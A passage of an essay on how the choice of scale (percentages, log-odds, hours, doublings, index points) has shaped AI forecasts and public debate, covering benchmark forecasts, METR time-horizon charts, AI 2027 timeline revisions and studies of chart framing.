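Evidence is thinnest for wars, elections and struggles between companies, the contests that matter most to the argument about power. They differ too much from one another for anyone to estimate r as they would in chess, and the two sides rarely differ only in intelligence. Researchers could run Barak and Edelman's two companies in a simulated market many times, with the same starting money and the same AI engineers. The results would show how much an AI chief executive adds in that market, but real competitors could also change the rules, find allies or refuse to deal with a company that no person runs.

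## How scale choices have shaped forecasts and public debate

Forecasters extend a trend past the last measurement. A trend that is straight on one scale curves on another, so the choice of scale can move a predicted date by years. But forecasts also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with units, such as an unexpected invention or a wrong guess about the pace of progress.

### Predicting exam scores in 2021

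In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. Steinhardt reviewed the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The forecasters had expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but slower on one that tests recognition of images altered to fool the system.

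The forecasters' miss on MATH looks worse in percentage points than in log-odds. They expected a gain of 5.8 percentage points and the actual gain was 43.4, so they foresaw 13% of it. In log-odds, they expected a gain of 0.67 and the actual gain was 2.61, so they foresaw 26%. On MMLU the choice of scale hardly matters, because the logistic curve is almost straight between 57% and 68%.

Extrapolating in log-odds would probably not have helped. MATH was new, so there was almost no trend to extend, and the predictions already followed a straight line in log-odds. The forecasters expected 52% in June 2025, and a straight log-odds line from 6.9% to 52% gives about 12% for June 2022. A straight line in percentage points gives about 17%, which is slightly closer to the result but still far too low.

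The error came from an invention, Google's Minerva, a fine-tuned model that used majority voting. Davidson and colleagues later estimated that its gain on MATH was equivalent to increasing training compute over a million times. Google released the result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

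A year later the best MATH score was 69.6%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Adding the previous year's gain again would have given a forecast of 94% if the gain was measured in percentage points, or 93% if it was measured in log-odds, so this time both forecasts would have been too high instead of too low. Steinhardt did much better by also estimating what particular improvements, such as larger models and more fine-tuning, might add. The actual score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast.

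The forecasters' more avoidable mistake in 2021 was overconfidence. One reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, another language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. A forecaster who knew of such cases could have kept a low central guess for MATH and still given a large jump a reasonable chance. Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, but that doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that worked without the limit, gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

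### Twenty-four hours by December

Percentages are also poorly suited to long-range forecasts. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains, nobody can predict benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2035, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge those systems don't exist yet. Time horizons have no maximum, so forecasters can extrapolate them as far as they like.

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast how long AI time horizons would be at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Recent progress seemed faster, so Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

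Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and on March 5 Cotra called her own forecast much too conservative. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it.

The new measurement could not justify such a large revision by itself. Its 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run pace. The bottom of the interval is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the top is nearly three times Cotra's year-end forecast. She gave more weight to simpler evidence. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also completed a few very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks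 or months.

By November the best published figure was about a work week. If a work week means 40 hours, that matches Cotra's 80th percentile, so the January forecast was low but not wildly wrong. If the figure doubled every 3.6 months, GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September would become about 80 by the end of December, which is closer to the March guess than to the January forecast.

Cotra misjudged the pace of progress. Doublings were a better unit than hours for this forecast, since a straight line in hours through GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would have reached only about 14 hours by the end of 2026. But a forecaster who uses doublings still has to estimate whether the next one will take seven months or four.

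Cotra also wonders whether the scale will still be meaningful for tasks that take several weeks. Several people could not usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and projects that take years of labor nearly always consist of smaller pieces. If AI systems could do any 80-hour piece and manage the division themselves, they might be able to complete projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But if it works even partly, going from 80 hours to 800 could be much easier than going from 8 to 80. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

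Forecasts without a scale have problems too. Cotra also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she thought this prediction had clearly failed by the summer, but found the result more ambiguous when she examined it.

### From task length to a date

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes AI companies automating their own research in 2027, followed by a rapid rise to superhuman AI. The team had mostly finished writing it before METR published its chart, but time horizons later became an important part of the team's forecasting models and of the debate about those models.

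To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the horizon at which AI could automate the work in question, the time the next doubling will take and the rate at which that time changes. In a simplified version, suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

total time = D × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

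Suppose the horizon is one hour today and automation requires about eight working years, or 16,000 hours. That is 14 doublings. If the next one takes five months, the date depends heavily on g:

| Each doubling takes | g | Time until eight working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 0.9 | 3.2 years |
| The same time | 1 | 5.8 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 1.1 | 11.7 years |

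With g at 0.9, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. Infinitely many doublings would take only 50 months, so the horizon would become infinite on a definite date.

The AI Futures Project's later model has a similar parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor," which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. In METR's list of limitations, Kwa notes that this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that little data exists to estimate it. The uncertainty comes from the scale itself, because nobody knows whether doublings remain equally hard for tasks that take several months or years.

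The required horizon is also a guess. According to Lewis, the AI Futures Project extends the 80% horizon to between about 3 and 125 years. In the simplified model, the effect of that range depends on the growth factor. It shifts the forecast date by 27 months if doublings take a constant five months, but by only about six months if each doubling is 10% faster than the last.

In one early check, AI progress fell short of the original scenario. A commenter on tdo's post with GPT-5's results pointed out that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August. Opus 4.5, released in November, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but only at the easier 50% standard. If its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon was under an hour.

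### Why the 2026 revision used a speed-up factor

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates much closer for a different reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about the result of assigning 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November.

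A speed-up factor is closer than a time horizon to what forecasters are trying to predict. To use a time horizon, they must convert task length into how much AI helps researchers, then convert that into the pace of a whole laboratory. METR's study estimated that pace directly, so neither conversion is needed, but the forecast then depends on one uncertain number.

The team tried several ways of predicting a "superhuman AI researcher," roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI:

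| What they extended or modeled | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgment, in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own speed-up, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's shares of research at different levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up added by each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

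After weighing these results, all the team's forecasters thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the revision, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%.

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on data from one company. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.4. If AI accounts for only half of a doubling in pace, its speed-up factor is 1.4. The predicted dates also depend on recent history, and the full model's predictions moved later when Lifland and colleagues kept only runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The revision also assumes, as METR does, that index points are equal.

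*AI 2027* can now look far too fast or slightly too slow, depending on the scale. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizons in the scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 114 times as long as Google's. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up of 1.7 puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons may disagree because AI can speed up research a great deal without completing long tasks alone, or because METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high. Neither comparison by itself shows whether the scenario was right.

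### A chart for every opinion

Most people who encounter time horizons see only METR's chart. According to Transformer, a Google DeepMind engineer described it as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter greatly. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reported that Wall Street investors were studying the chart too, and that optimists, people worried about catastrophe and company executives all found support in it for their beliefs. When METR's own researchers were asked in April for the chance that an "intelligence explosion" would start in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

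Skeptics also had a favorite METR result, the 2025 trial in which programmers worked about 20% more slowly with AI. A follow-up in early 2026 estimated that AI now probably made them about 20% faster. Both results measure how long people take to do particular work with AI's help, and neither contradicts a rise in the length of tasks that AI can do alone.

News reports sometimes treated task length as a measure of capability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a doubling of the time horizon roughly every seven months as AI "getting twice as good".

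Another essay, *METR Time Horizons*, restated the trend as growth per year, putting the recent increase at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. It took this as a sign that AGI might be about three years away, but expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth in a year sounds more dramatic than the equivalent doubling time of 3.6 months.

MIT Technology Review tried to correct such readings in February 2026 and called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. The journalist Derek Thompson, who later wrote his own guide to the misunderstandings, quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx as telling the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph." The magazine returned to the subject in November, when METR published its update. According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, the main question had become whether progress on work a computer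 can check carries over to work that requires judgment.

METR also reported its results for judgment on a different kind of scale, an ordinal one. On designing evaluations, models had gone in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar," although METR's staff still considered none of the designs useful. These labels show improvement, but nobody can extrapolate from them to forecast a date.

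### A straight line and a steep curve

In August 2026 Lewis set two popular charts side by side. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI progress looked like a fairly straight, shallow line. Measured in hours, the time horizon rose so steeply that the same years looked like the start of an explosion. Three models that appear on both scales show how this happens:

| Measure | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (29 months) | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (13 months) | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
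|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index | 24 points | 19 points | 1.8 |
| Time horizon in doublings | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Time horizon in hours | 2.2 | about 38 | about 38 |

Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a little under five index points in both periods, so the index and the logarithm of the horizon show nearly the same trend. When the horizon is measured in hours, an acceleration by a factor of 1.8 becomes an acceleration by a factor of 38. People who agree on every test result can therefore argue for steady progress using the index or for an explosion using the hours.

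Lewis finds the same pattern within METR's results. Each doubling of the horizon corresponded to a score about six percentage points higher on METR's whole collection of tasks. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the horizon over a year adds about 20 points. The horizon in hours is useful to someone who wants to assign longer tasks, and the percentage score is useful to someone with a fixed list of tasks like METR's.

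### Mythos and the 50% line

The argument became heated in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of around 16 hours. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph, because METR's tasks could no longer show the model's limits. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that the chart covered only software, that a 50% success rate was a low bar, and that METR's tasks would still be difficult if the required success rate were 80% or 95%.

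These objections are right about what the chart covers. If Mythos had GPT-5's slope, its time horizon would fall from 16 hours at 50% success to about 2.9 hours at 80%. But using the 80% threshold lowers the curve without making it less steep, since METR's 50% and 80% horizons had grown at a similar pace.

Marcus also compared the trend with a baby who doubles in weight in four months but will not keep doing so until college. That is a good argument against extending an exponential forever, but it can't be used to predict when the slowdown will come. If GPT-6 Astra's work week means 40 hours, the horizon doubled another 1.3 times between April and September.

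Marcus reassured readers that Mythos was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Being on trend means that progress has not suddenly accelerated, but it can still be fast. The index has recently risen by 14 points a year, and the horizon doubles with every gain of just under five points, so a model exactly on trend has a horizon about eight times as long as that of a model from a year earlier.

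Exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis and curves upward steeply on a linear one. One reader got this backwards, replying that the logarithmic axis made ordinary progress look exponential and that a linear axis would show steady gains.

Marcus made a more useful prediction with a measure of paid work, guessing that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. By November, a later model had the best score, 41.3%. That result doesn't settle his prediction about Mythos, but it shows how soon the best available model exceeded 20%.

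### When a nearly full test looks like a slowdown

Percentages have misled skeptics too. In April 2024, Marcus's *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* plotted MMLU scores for successive OpenAI models. He saw huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but little improvement in GPT-4 Turbo, which he called tentative evidence of diminishing returns.

GPT-3 had scored about 44% and GPT-4 about 86%, so the chart could not have shown another gain of 42 points, which would have required a score of 128%. MMLU's faulty questions further reduced the room for improvement. The chart also compared almost three years of development, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with a period of 13 months.

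Marcus's essay also came at an unlucky time, April 2024, which was Epoch AI's first estimate of when progress on its index accelerated. Newer tests that models had not saturated could show gains that MMLU could not.

The claim had some truth, though. The best index score rose only about four points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which is slow by later standards. Models without reasoning also continued to improve less than half as fast as reasoning models. So returns from the older approach may have been diminishing, but MMLU was a poor test of that.

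Later in 2024, Marcus's *CONFIRMED* relied on other evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen had said that adding more chips no longer brought the same gains in intelligence, and a technology editor had reported that improvements were slowing down in OpenAI's next model. These claims were about one way of improving models. Some readers mistakenly concluded that AI progress as a whole would stall because they overlooked other ways, such as reasoning.

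### How people respond to framing

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people draw different conclusions from the same AI results when the scale changes. The closest evidence comes from charts of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could also be drawn with linear or logarithmic axes.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, showed Americans the same death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of those who saw the linear chart answered a basic question about it correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The scale also affected how worried people were and which policies they preferred. A Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues (2020), *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*,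 found no effect on support for restrictions. The evidence that logarithmic charts are harder to read is therefore stronger than the evidence that they change political opinions.

Medical researchers have studied the choice between relative and absolute figures for longer. In *The Framing Effect of Relative and Absolute Risk*, Malenka and colleagues (1993) asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs, one described by its relative reduction in risk and the other by its absolute reduction. About 57% chose the drug with the relative figure, and about 15% chose the one with the absolute figure.

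AI results can also be reported in relative or absolute terms. Waymo's "82% fewer injury crashes" is a relative figure. The absolute difference per trip is too small for a passenger to notice, but over millions of trips a week it would add up to noticeably fewer injury crashes in a city.
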